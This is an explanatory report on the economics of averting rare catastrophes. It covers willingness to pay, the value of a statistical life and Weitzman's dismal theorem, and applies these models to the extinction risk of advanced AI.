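# Paying to Avert Rare Catastrophes: What Economic Models Imply for Advanced AI

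## How economists price a disaster that may never happen

Economists who work on catastrophic risk study how much a society should sacrifice to avoid an unlikely but very large disaster. They have considered nuclear accidents, asteroid strikes, climate change, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. With AI, the danger and the benefit come from the same source. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) examines the conditions under which society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. After forty years, people would be about 45 times richer, compared with 2.2 times richer at 2 percent growth. Economists ask how much of that gain people should give up to reduce the risk. The risk is hard to estimate, but *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites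 a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

### Willingness to pay

Economists usually measure the value of avoiding a disaster by society's willingness to pay (WTP). *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) defines WTP as the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up, now and in every later year, to achieve a goal such as removing a risk. If WTP is 5 percent, people would be equally well off living with the risk or removing it and consuming 5 percent less every year.

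WTP is the most people should pay to avert a disaster. Whether they should pay also depends on the cost, which Martin and Pindyck express in the same unit, as a permanent tax on consumption just large enough to fund whatever averts the disaster. If the WTP is 5 percent and the tax is 2 percent, the policy is worth having, and the difference is its net benefit. If the tax is 8 percent, people are better off living with the risk. Sometimes no amount of money can remove a risk, and then a high WTP is not a reason to spend. With AI, safety may also require delay, and economists can express the cost of that delay as a share of consumption.

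### Utility, time and chance

To find a WTP, an economist has to say how much worse a poor year is than a rich one. Nearly all the models use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η), with u(C) = ln C when η = 1.

C is consumption and η (eta) is relative risk aversion, which determines how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. The value of that unit is C^(−η), so for someone ten times richer it is worth a tenth as much if η = 1 and a hundredth as much if η = 2.

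| Consumption | Utility, η = 1 | Utility, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −2 |
| 1 (today) | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.39 | −0.25 |
| 45 | 3.81 | −0.02 |
| no limit | no limit | 0 |

Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility when η = 1, but only half as much as the previous doubling when η = 2. With η = 2, utility approaches a ceiling, so the first doubling provides about half the gain of a 45-fold increase, and losing half of today's consumption hurts as much as unlimited wealth would help. Economists call utility with such a ceiling bounded, and CRRA utility is bounded whenever η is above 1. Much of the disagreement about AI in later sections comes from different choices of η. Martin and Pindyck report that work in finance and macroeconomics puts η between 2 and 5, though they regard it as a choice for policymakers with no single correct value.

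Time preference, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which economists discount future wellbeing only because it comes later. At 2 percent, which Martin and Pindyck use in their numerical examples, wellbeing 35 years from now counts half as much as wellbeing today. At 1 percent, which Jones uses in the 2025 paper, it takes 69 years for the weight to fall by half. Some economists, including Nicholas Stern, hold that the ethical rate is zero. Growth also lowers the value of an extra unit of later consumption. If consumption doubles over 35 years and η = 2, an extra unit then is worth a quarter of a unit now, and a 2 percent time preference reduces that to an eighth.

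Disasters that can recur have an arrival rate, λ (lambda), the expected number per year. Martin and Pindyck's illustrative figure for a very deadly virus is 0.02, or one every fifty years on average, which makes the chance of at least one in the next twenty years about 33 percent. For a climate catastrophe they use 0.004, which makes the twenty-year chance under 8 percent. An arrival rate suits extinction badly because extinction can happen only once. A one-time probability p is simpler, as is a hazard h, the probability per year of exposure. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year for ten years gives a p of about 1 percent.

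Martin and Pindyck give a two-period example. Society consumes 1 today and would consume 1 later, but a catastrophe is certain to halve the later amount. With η = 2 and no time preference, welfare is −1 today and −2 later, or −3 in all. If society averts the catastrophe by giving up a fraction w of consumption in both periods, total welfare is −2/(1−w). These welfare levels are equal when w is one third, so the WTP is one third of consumption.

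If the catastrophe has only a 10 percent chance of happening, expected welfare without action is −2.1 and the WTP falls to 4.8 percent. That is nearly twice the expected loss, which is 2.5 percent of total consumption, because the loss would come when people were already poor. With η = 1 they would pay 3.4 percent. Such calculations can break down when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse.

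### From a small risk of death to a dollar figure

To price disasters that kill people, economists need to put a value on the risk of death. The standard measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the cut. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains it with a group of 100,000 people. If each person would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, the group would together pay $10 million for a change that prevents one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. That figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk and doesn't measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

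In utility terms, as Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, show, the VSL for someone whose risk of death is low is

VSL = (utility if alive − utility if dead) / (utility of one extra dollar).

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from choices such as taking a riskier job for higher pay. Martin and Pindyck find that most estimates are between 3 and 10 times lifetime consumption, with an average near 7. Estimates in dollars also vary widely, and one study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist implied only $3 to $4 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is the basis for an official figure that has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The EPA, however, has decided to stop counting the monetary value of health benefits when it sets air pollution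 limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

Jones applies the VSL to AI by multiplying a 1 percent risk of death by $10 million, which gives $100,000 per person. That is more than the $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year, but it is a one-time sum that buys protection for all the years a person has left. If the danger falls within the next ten or twenty years, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year might be appropriate, before adjusting for how effective the spending is.

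That calculation contains most of the case for large spending on AI safety. Its weak point is that it applies the same price per unit of risk to a one percent risk as to the risk in the EPA's example, which is a thousand times smaller. Whether that price holds when the deaths happen all at once is a separate problem.

The formula implies that the VSL should rise faster than income if η is above 1, because an extra dollar loses value quickly as people get rich, while being alive does not. But Martin and Pindyck cite estimates in which a 10 percent rise in income raises the VSL by only 5 or 6 percent, which the legal scholar Louis Kaplow showed to be inconsistent with η above 1. This conflict matters for AI because the claim that richer people should tolerate less risk depends on life becoming more valuable relative to consumption.

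### Lost consumption, lost lives and extinction

The models differ in what they count as the disaster, and the difference affects the answer as much as the probabilities do.

In Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model, a catastrophe permanently lowers consumption but kills no one. The economy then grows at its old rate from that lower level, and the same kind of catastrophe can happen again.

A pandemic can kill many people while barely changing the consumption of those who survive. The influenza of 1918–19 did this, killing some 4 to 5 percent of the people of Europe and the United States. Martin and Pindyck's 2020 model therefore treats survivors' consumption as unchanged and adds up the losses of those who die.

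Jones sets utility after extinction to zero and adds a positive constant to the utility function of the living. The constant is large enough to make being alive better than being dead, and it is chosen so that the value of remaining life matches the VSL. The loss from extinction is then finite and equals all the utility that people would otherwise have enjoyed. Without the constant, utility when η = 2 is −1/C, which is always negative, so extinction would count as an improvement. Modeling extinction as consumption falling to zero would instead send utility to minus infinity, and any chance of extinction, however small, would justify giving up almost everything to remove it. When η is above 1, the constant is also the upper limit on utility, so no amount of AI-driven growth can raise the value of a year above it.

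The constant drops out of the calculation when a catastrophe only reduces consumption, so Martin and Pindyck don't need one. Anyone modelling extinction must also decide whether to count people not yet born. Jones's baseline gives them no weight, so the case for spending depends on the benefits to people alive today.

### Why ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to evaluate projects. For a dam, analysts add up the flood damage it would prevent, value everything at current prices, and recommend building it if the total exceeds the cost. This works because the dam is marginal, meaning too small to change the economy around it. Consumption is practically the same with or without the dam, and so is the value of an extra dollar.

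This does not work for a catastrophe that halves consumption. In the two-period example with η = 2, a unit of later consumption is worth one unit today if the disaster does not happen, so the half unit at stake is worth half a unit. If the disaster does happen, later consumption is so scarce that each unit is worth four units today. The same half unit is then worth two units, twice everything society can spend today. Neither price is right for the whole change, so the analyst has to use the utility function directly, as the WTP calculation does.

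AI shifts prices in the other direction. In an economy 45 times richer, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/45 as much as it is today if η = 1, and about 1/2,000 as much if η = 2. Valuing the growth lost to caution at today's prices therefore greatly overstates the loss.

Large projects also change one another's value. If a society has already given up a tenth of its consumption, each further unit it gives up reduces welfare by about 23 percent more, again with η = 2. Dasgupta, Sen and Marglin made this general point about interdependent projects in 1972, as did Little and Mirrlees in 1974. Martin and Pindyck criticize studies of climate catastrophe for ignoring it and looking at climate alone, as if no other disaster were possible and no other policy had to be paid for.

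### Where the models came from

Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that cuts a society's consumption to zero. The loss can be temporary, as with radioactive pollution from a power plant, or irreversible. An irreversible loss ends the planner's horizon early, which is close to how economists now treat extinction.

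The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner brought cost-benefit reasoning about human extinction to a wide readership in *Catastrophe* (2004). He divided yearly spending against a risk by the loss it would cause, which gave the probability implied by that spending. If the real probability was much higher, he concluded that society was spending too little. He put the loss from human extinction by an asteroid at $600 trillion: 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) found the conclusions more persuasive than the method. Posner's ratio ignores whether spending can reduce a risk, and a risk that no spending can reduce deserves none, whatever its size. Parson also objected to the $50,000, which came from an arbitrary hundredfold cut in the value of life for risks below one in a million. For a smaller and likelier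 asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, a quarter of humanity, Posner went back to $2 million a life and arrived at a loss of $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction.

A separate line of work began with financial markets. In 2006 the economist Robert Barro took up Thomas Rietz's older idea that shares earn so much more than safe bonds because investors fear rare economic collapses. Barro used the wars and depressions of the twentieth century to estimate that the chance of a collapse, defined as a fall in output per person of 15 percent or more, is 1.5 to 2 percent a year. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2007), he applied the same model to welfare and found that society would give up as much as 20 percent of GDP every year to eliminate such disasters, compared with about 1.5 percent to eliminate ordinary booms and recessions. This evidence is firmer than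 anything available for AI because it comes from disasters that actually happened, but most people survived those disasters.

Weitzman's work on climate risk came next, followed by Martin and Pindyck's two papers and Jones's work on AI. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) used standard cost-benefit analysis to reach a conclusion close to Jones's. They argued that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk, even without assuming longtermism, the view that the interests of far-future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions.

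### Notation

These authors often use different letters for the same quantity, and sometimes the same letter for different quantities. This report uses the letters in the left-hand column for all the models that follow.

| Symbol | Meaning | Letters in the original papers |
|---|---|---|
| w | WTP, as a fraction of consumption | |
| τ | Cost of a policy, as a permanent tax on consumption | |
| η | Relative risk aversion | γ or θ in Jones |
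| ρ | Time preference, per year | δ in Martin and Pindyck |
| λ | Arrival rate of a repeatable catastrophe, per year | |
| p | One-time probability of extinction | δ in Jones (2025) |
| h | Probability of extinction per year of exposure | |
| g | Growth rate of consumption per person | |
| v | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | |

The letter δ is the easiest symbol to misread in the original papers because it is a discount rate in Martin and Pindyck and the chance that everyone dies in Jones's 2025 paper. Martin and Pindyck's 2020 paper also uses ρ for a discount rate on total consumption that allows for growth in population and income.

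## Weitzman's dismal theorem: when the worst outcomes dominate the sum

The previous section calculated each WTP from an average of possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This works if the total approaches a finite value as the analyst adds rarer and worse outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) set out conditions under which the total grows without limit, and called this result the dismal theorem.

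In a paper on climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman used 22 published studies to estimate how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He put the chance of more than 7°C at about 5 percent and the chance of more than 10°C at about 1 percent. After allowing for the methane and other gases that warming would release from thawing ground, he used a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, some two centuries from now. He called these figures very crude guesses, and his paper was about their crudeness. Nobody has observed a world 20°C warmer, so past data give little idea of how likely one is.

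### From an unknown spread to an infinite price

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1. Future consumption C, after all climate damage, is uncertain. Weitzman works with its logarithm, Y = ln C, so no change is Y = 0, a halving is Y = −0.69 and a fall to 1 percent of today's level is Y = −4.6.

He then asks how much consumption people would give up today to have one more sure unit in the future, meaning a unit that arrives however badly things turn out. For small amounts, with CRRA utility, the price is

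price = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)],

where β is the weight on future wellbeing and E stands for the average over all possible futures. With η = 2, a future in which consumption has fallen to 1 percent adds 10,000 times its own probability to the average, because an extra unit is worth that much more to people so poor.

Suppose that Y follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The price is then finite:

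price = β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

The price rises very quickly with s. If η = 2, μ = 0 and β = 1, it is 1.6 when s = 0.5, 7.4 when s = 1 and about 3,000 when s = 2.

In practice nobody knows s. Weitzman supposes that people infer it from n past observations, which stand in for the findings of n scientific or economic studies. They start with a prior in which the probability of a given s is proportional to s^(−k), so large values are unlikely but never impossible. He chose this form because it doesn't depend on the units of measurement. After people update the prior using Bayes' rule, some probability remains that s is 5 or 10, however much data they have, and that probability falls only as a power of s. The price at s = 10 is e^200. Averaged over every value of s that people can't exclude, the price is infinite.

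The same thing is visible in the distribution of Y itself. Averaging bell curves of different widths produces a Student-t distribution:

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nV)]^(−(n+k)/2),

where V is the variance of the observations. Near the middle it looks almost exactly like a bell curve. Far from the middle, the probability falls only as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k.

Economists in this debate call a tail thin if probabilities fall exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, as in a normal distribution, and fat if they fall more slowly, as in a Student-t or Pareto distribution. The difference is slight until outcomes become extreme, when it grows enormous. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a normal and a Pareto distribution to the same two probabilities, a 50 percent chance that doubled carbon dioxide causes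 more than 3°C of warming and a 15 percent chance that it causes more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 6°C was 2 percent under the normal distribution and 6 percent under the Pareto. The chance of more than 10°C was 0.00007 percent under the normal distribution and 1.4 percent, or 20,000 times higher, under the Pareto.

A fat tail makes the price infinite because, for bad enough outcomes, the value of extra consumption rises faster than the probability falls. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, each one-unit fall in Y multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption by 7.4. Between Y = −3 and Y = −4, the probability falls by a factor of about 18, so the worse outcome adds less to the sum. Between Y = −10 and Y = −11, it falls by a factor of only 2.6, so the worse outcome adds more. This reversal happens near Y = −5, where consumption is 0.7 percent of today's, and beyond that point the amounts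 added keep growing without limit.

The turning point moves further out as knowledge improves. If n + k = 100, it is near Y = −50, where consumption is a fraction with 21 zeros after the decimal point. Nobody could live on even a billion times that amount. The infinity is mathematically correct, but when data are plentiful it comes from outcomes that have no physical meaning.

The infinite quantity is the price of one more sure unit of future consumption, not the damage from climate change or the WTP to prevent it, which cannot exceed 100 percent of consumption. The result holds for any finite n, any k and any rate of time preference, and for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption falls. Climate economists had argued for years about the right value of ρ, but Weitzman concluded that this choice might matter less than how they treated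 catastrophes.

### The floor on consumption

Weitzman didn't leave the price infinite. He put a floor D under consumption, which he thought of as the starvation level at which people die, and tied it to the value of survival. Let L be the value of a statistical life, measured in units of consumption. (Weitzman writes λ, which in this report is an arrival rate.) He meant it to cover something larger than one life, such as the value of civilization. If death has a utility of zero and current consumption is 1, then L = U(1)/U′(1), and with CRRA utility

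D = [1 + (η − 1)L]^(−1/(η−1)).

For η = 2, this is D = 1/(1 + L). Weitzman valued one human life at roughly 100 times yearly consumption, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. If civilization is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is 0.1 percent.

With the floor in place, the price is finite. The dismal theorem is that the price grows without limit as L rises and the floor falls toward zero. For any given floor, enough data will bring the price close to its true value, but however much data there is, a low enough floor will make the price arbitrarily high. Economists have some idea of the right η and ρ but very little idea of the right L for the end of civilization, and the price can depend on L more than on anything else.

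Weitzman illustrates this with a catastrophe that ends all life with probability 0.5 percent. If η = 2 and L = 1,000, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. His utility function gives a simple formula for any one-time probability p when η = 2:

w = pL / (1 + pL).

Lowering L from 1,000 to 100 cuts the WTP from 83 to 33 percent. The WTP therefore depends heavily on the value placed on survival even in the simplest case, which has no fat tail because there is only one bad outcome and its probability is known.

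### A high price for the first unit

Much of the early criticism was about the difference between the price of one more unit and the total amount worth paying. This report's own example assumes that η = 2, there is no time preference, and the fraction c of normal consumption left in the future is equally likely to be anything between m and 1. The price of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is then the average of 1/c² over that range, which is exactly 1/m.

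Total WTP is the fraction w of future consumption people would give up to be certain that their consumption, before subtracting this payment, will be full. It solves 1/(1 − w) = ln(1/m)/(1 − m). The last column of the table shows how much consumption people who consume 1 today would choose to move into the future if they could move it one for one, with no risk of losing it.

| Lowest possible consumption, m | Price of one more sure unit | Total WTP for certainty | Best amount to set aside |
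|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 61% | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 79% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 86% | 33% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% | 33% |

The price rises a hundredfold between the first row and the third, while total WTP rises by 25 percentage points and the best reserve hardly changes. Total WTP approaches 100 percent as m shrinks, but so slowly that it reaches 95 percent only when m is about two billionths. Even when the price is infinite, people set aside only a third of their consumption, because the high price applies only to the first small part of the reserve. With m at 0.1 percent, a reserve of 1 percent of normal consumption lowers the price from 1,000 to 90.

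Horowitz and Lange (2014) proved in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* that, in general, the best amount to spend on protection is still finite even where Weitzman's price is the right tool. Larry Karp reached a similar conclusion. In both analyses, an infinite price means only that society should transfer more than a tiny amount to the future.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepted the proof but not the dismissal. It assumes that people can deliver consumption to the future with certainty, and Millner doubted that any climate policy does this. Cutting emissions changes the odds of a disaster and leaves some chance of it. He therefore let spending change the probabilities instead. Suppose that at high temperatures T the probability density falls as T^(−g), while damage reduces consumption in proportion to T^(−γ). Expected welfare is finite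 only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

With γ = 2, as in a standard climate model, and g = 2, as in one simple model of warming, η has to be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage, γ = 6.7, it has to be below 1.15. If no affordable policy thins the tail enough to meet this condition, the only limit on total WTP is everything we have. Horowitz and Lange's point therefore rules out an infinite price for anything like a safe store of food, but not for policies that only improve the odds.

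### Fat tails and steep utility together

William Nordhaus, who built the climate model with γ = 2, objected that a fat tail alone doesn't make the price infinite. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) sets the probability density of very low consumption proportional to C^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite whenever η is below 1 + k. The price becomes infinite if the tail is fat enough for a given η, or if η is high enough for a given tail, but only when the value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

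Nordhaus looked for such tails in ten-year declines in output per person, using data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1.1 percent of cases. His estimates of the tail parameter were mostly around 4. With a value of 3, the price would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he thought was higher than people's normal aversion to risk. He concluded that nobody had yet found a case in which the theorem clearly applied.

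The evidence is less reassuring than that conclusion. For the very worst declines, of more than 70 percent, his estimate was 2.4, which lowers the threshold to about 3.4, inside Martin and Pindyck's range of 2 to 5. The estimate also rests on few cases, with Liberia's collapse prominent among them. All these countries declined while the rest of the world kept producing, trading and sending aid, which would not be true in a global disaster.

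Nordhaus applies a power law to consumption, while Weitzman applies one to the logarithm of consumption. A power law in consumption is only an exponential tail in the logarithm, so Weitzman's tail is much fatter and makes the price infinite for every positive η. His tail comes from his choice of prior, which describes what people believe before they see any data. Millner points out that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior for s and therefore a thin tail. Nordhaus adds that scientists know a good deal about the climate from physics, so they don't have to learn everything from a sample.

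Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had already answered this kind of argument in 2009, noting that even if temperature has a limit, nobody knows how much damage the highest temperatures would do. Nordhaus's model, extended to 10°C, gives a loss of 19 percent of output. If the economy grows at 2 percent a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times, the same as if growth had been 1.9 percent. Weitzman found it hard to believe that 10°C would do so little damage, and a damage function of that kind makes catastrophe unimportant whatever the shape of the tail.

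### How much is an extra unit worth to the ruined?

Robert Pindyck, who later co-wrote the two Martin and Pindyck papers, thought the problem was the utility function. When consumption is close to zero, an extra unit must be worth a great deal, perhaps as much as a life, but its value is still finite. Pindyck (2010), *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, therefore caps the value of an extra unit once consumption falls to some low level.

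He compared two distributions of warming, a thin-tailed exponential and a fat-tailed Pareto, that both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. Consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so 10°C of warming destroys 91 percent of it. With η = 2 and no limit on the value of an extra unit, the expected value is 13 under the thin tail and infinite under the fat one. With a limit, his formulas give these expected values:

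| Consumption at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 13 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 298 |

In the first two rows, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one, which surprised many readers of Weitzman. The two distributions match at 4.5°C, but the thin-tailed exponential puts more weight on moderately bad outcomes just below and above that temperature. Those outcomes dominate the sum once there is a limit to how bad the worst outcomes can get. Pindyck concluded that knowing whether a tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself. Sensible policy depends on the whole distribution, the damage and the cost of reducing it.

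The lower half of the table illustrates Weitzman's 2011 reply. He called the infinity a side show and said the real problem was that the answer isn't robust. Imposing a limit removes the infinity, but there is no evidence for where the limit should be. Moving it from 10 percent of consumption to 0.1 percent makes almost no difference in the thin-tailed column but multiplies the result by 25 in the fat-tailed column.

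Weitzman used the value of a statistical life to show how hard it is to put a limit on WTP. At $10 million, a statistical life is worth 200 years of average US income. His fat-tailed estimate gave about a 1 in 20 chance of 10°C or more of warming if greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million. If such warming meant the death of humanity, avoiding that risk would be worth about ten years' income per person. He said the calculation had serious flaws. The warming would take centuries to arrive, which would lower the figure, and losing all of humanity rather than one person would raise it by an unknown amount.

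He also argued that uncertainty about the tail is itself a reason for caution. If a policymaker thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models each have a 50 percent chance of being right, policy should be closer to the fat-tailed advice, because ignoring a real fat tail does far more harm than insuring against one that isn't there. He compared the policymaker to a homeowner who hears from one adviser that fire insurance is unnecessary and from another that it is essential, and who should not decide between them by tossing a coin.

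### Utility functions with a limit built in

Other economists wanted to replace CRRA utility altogether. In *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, Arrow and Priebsch (2014) started from the fact that gambles with infinite expected utility contradict the axioms of expected utility theory. Economists must therefore either exclude fat-tailed distributions or use a bounded utility function. Arrow and Priebsch proposed several functions that are bounded both above and below.

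CRRA utility is never bounded both above and below. It has a ceiling but no floor when η is above 1, a floor but no ceiling when η is below 1, and neither when η = 1. Arrow and Priebsch link boundedness on both sides to relative risk aversion that rises with wealth, which means the very poor are less averse to proportional losses than the rich. CRRA utility instead assumes that relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth.

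Millner's suggestion, a standard function in finance, is

U(C) = ζ(ν + C/η)^(1−η),

where ζ is a constant that keeps utility rising with consumption. This amounts to CRRA utility for someone who also has a guaranteed income of ην that no disaster can take away. The value of an extra unit then has a finite maximum at C = 0. In Millner's example, with η = 4 and a very fat tail, the price of a sure future unit falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1. Above 1 it hardly changes, and he suggested that values in that range might suit catastrophic risks.

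That solution can understate risk aversion at ordinary incomes. With η = 4 and ν = 1, the guaranteed income is four times what people consume today, and their relative risk aversion at today's consumption is only 0.8, well below the usual range. Setting ν to 0.01 raises it to 3.8, but an extra unit of consumption in total ruin is then worth about 457,000 times as much as a unit today, and the answer is again very sensitive to the tail. A utility function would need a more flexible form to keep risk aversion in the usual range at ordinary incomes and the value of extra consumption moderate near zero.

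Millner also cites Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that, with bounded utility, the ranking of any two policies doesn't depend on events of sufficiently small probability. He took this to settle the matter for the choice of policy, however low the bound, but how small the probability must be depends on the bound. If the worst outcome is a million times worse than an ordinary loss, a one-in-a-million chance of it can still change the decision.

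In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), Weitzman called an infinite price "an absurd result" and said that something in the underlying model must be wrong. He gave several candidates, including CRRA utility near zero consumption and the assumption of a fat tail, for which he said he had no good justification. He thought Millner's assessment was fair. He still warned that an analysis of a possible catastrophe has to examine the extreme outcomes and cannot assume them away. The criticism defeats the claim that extreme outcomes must always dominate, but not this warning or his 2011 point about robustness. Martin and Pindyck later avoided the problem by limiting how fat the tails in their model could be.

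### Does the theorem apply to AI?

In 2009 Weitzman included AI, which he called "runaway computer systems," among about half a dozen other threats that might compare with climate change at their worst. The rest were biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, exotic particles called strangelets, pandemics and nuclear proliferation. In 2011 he changed the phrase to "runaway rogue computers." Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" among the events that might deserve attention even if climate change didn't qualify.

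Weitzman thought each threat might deserve its own analysis but felt that climate change was the most worrying. He gave reasons to worry less about asteroids and genetically modified crops. Astronomers know the orbits of many asteroids and how often large ones have struck, and modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants because natural selection has already tried countless mutations. In his terms, both threats have a high n + k, meaning plenty of data or strong prior knowledge. He offered no such reason for computers. Nobody has a record of earlier encounters with machines more capable than people, and no well-understood law limits the damage they could do. Advanced AI therefore fits his test of little knowledge and a potentially unlimited loss at least as well as climate change does.

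But extinction is a single event, while the theorem concerns a range of ever-lower consumption levels whose probabilities are uncertain. The theorem's price also loses its meaning under extinction, since one more guaranteed unit of consumption is worth nothing if no one is alive to consume it. In a related criticism of the climate debate, Millner pointed out that Weitzman's welfare function ignores population size, even though consumption cannot fall to zero without people dying.

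Weitzman's own floor gives extinction a finite cost, as Jones's constant does, and the formula w = pL/(1 + pL) gives the share of consumption people would pay to avoid it. L depends on the period over which people pay. If they pay over a whole lifetime, an average VSL of about 7 times lifetime consumption gives L = 7. The WTP is then 26 percent of consumption to remove a 5 percent risk of extinction and 6.5 percent to remove a 1 percent risk. These figures leave out everything that AI might add to consumption, but they are large and finite, and they don't depend on any assumption about tails. If L were 1,000, because people gave great weight to future generations, the WTP for a 5 percent risk would be 98 percent. The result still depends heavily on L, which nobody knows well. But people can at least discuss L, because it is a judgment about the value of human survival rather than the rate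 at which an unobserved probability declines.

Uncertainty about the probability also doesn't have the effect it had in the climate model, where not knowing s made extreme outcomes more likely and gave the distribution a fat tail. With one possible disaster, expected welfare depends only on the average estimate of p. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent should act as if it were 5.05 percent. The average is at least half the higher estimate, however low the other one is, so Weitzman's argument about the two insurance advisers still applies, though the rest of his statistical argument does not.

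AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe, 5 or 10 percent, are also too high to count as a remote tail. If they are roughly right, the case for spending on safety doesn't depend on a fat tail. Pindyck similarly argued about climate change that people should act on a threat that is nearly existential, not wildly improbable, and within their power to reduce, without waiting for a debate about utility functions. The estimates may be badly wrong, but then the dispute is about whether the probability is 5 percent or 0.05 percent and what would reduce it.

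The theorem applies more strongly to AI disasters that people survive. An economy that collapsed to a few percent of its present size and never recovered would be the kind of outcome Weitzman had in mind. Nobody can say how the probability declines as the collapse gets deeper. Some conceivable outcomes might even be worse than death, which would put them below a floor set at death.

AI's potential gains may also have a fat tail, whereas climate change has no comparable prospect of making everyone a thousand times richer. Suppose η = 1, so utility is ln C and has no ceiling, and the chance of ln C exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x. The average gain in utility is then infinite. This reverses the dismal theorem's conclusion, since people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty for a chance at that gain. Millner traces the problem to the mathematician Karl Menger, who showed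 in 1934 that every unbounded utility function allows some version of the St. Petersburg paradox, a gamble with infinite expected utility for which no sensible person would pay much. If losses are also unbounded, the sum can contain both plus and minus infinity, which leaves it undefined. An η above 1 puts a ceiling on the gains, and Jones's results depend on that ceiling.

### Letting tiny probabilities decide

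Nordhaus used an asteroid to illustrate a problem with utility functions that fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Suppose people could deflect the asteroid for $10 trillion, and a collision would reduce consumption to zero. Under such a utility function, they should pay whether the chance of a collision is one in ten billion or one in a number with a million zeros. The same reasoning would justify spending most of the world's income to prevent any sufficiently terrible outcome someone could describe, however far-fetched.

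Such reasoning also doesn't clearly favor one action over another. Weitzman raised the possibility that his principle, taken literally, would freeze all progress, and he noted that proposed remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, carry their own risks of catastrophe. An advanced AI system could conceivably destroy humanity or be the only means of stopping a devastating plague. If the losses from building it and from not building it are both infinite, the calculation cannot compare them.

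Weitzman objected to the obvious response of ignoring probabilities below some cutoff, since it treats a small and uncertain probability as exactly zero merely because it is small and uncertain. The choice of cutoff would then decide the answer in just the cases where the tail matters. Nordhaus suggested testing whether the cutoff matters by repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events. A city planning for earthquakes, for example, can work out the best building code for a once-in-a-century earthquake, then for a once-in-a-thousand-years one, and so on. If the code stops changing, the planners can safely leave out rarer earthquakes; otherwise, their answer depends on where they stopped.

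A finite value of life is the better answer because it makes the cutoff unnecessary. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. Small risks of that loss still count, in proportion to their probability. Removing a one-in-ten-billion chance of it is worth $8 million, so nobody should spend $10 trillion to do so. Spending $10 trillion becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and a risk of several percent is hundreds of times higher.

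## Martin and Pindyck on several catastrophes at once

Weitzman and his critics mostly considered one disaster at a time. In 2015, Martin and Pindyck asked what changes when a society faces several. Suppose a society faces five possible catastrophes, and people would pay more to avert each one than averting it would cost. An ordinary cost-benefit test favors averting all five. Martin and Pindyck found that society may do better to avert only three, and not necessarily the three with the highest ratios of benefit to cost.

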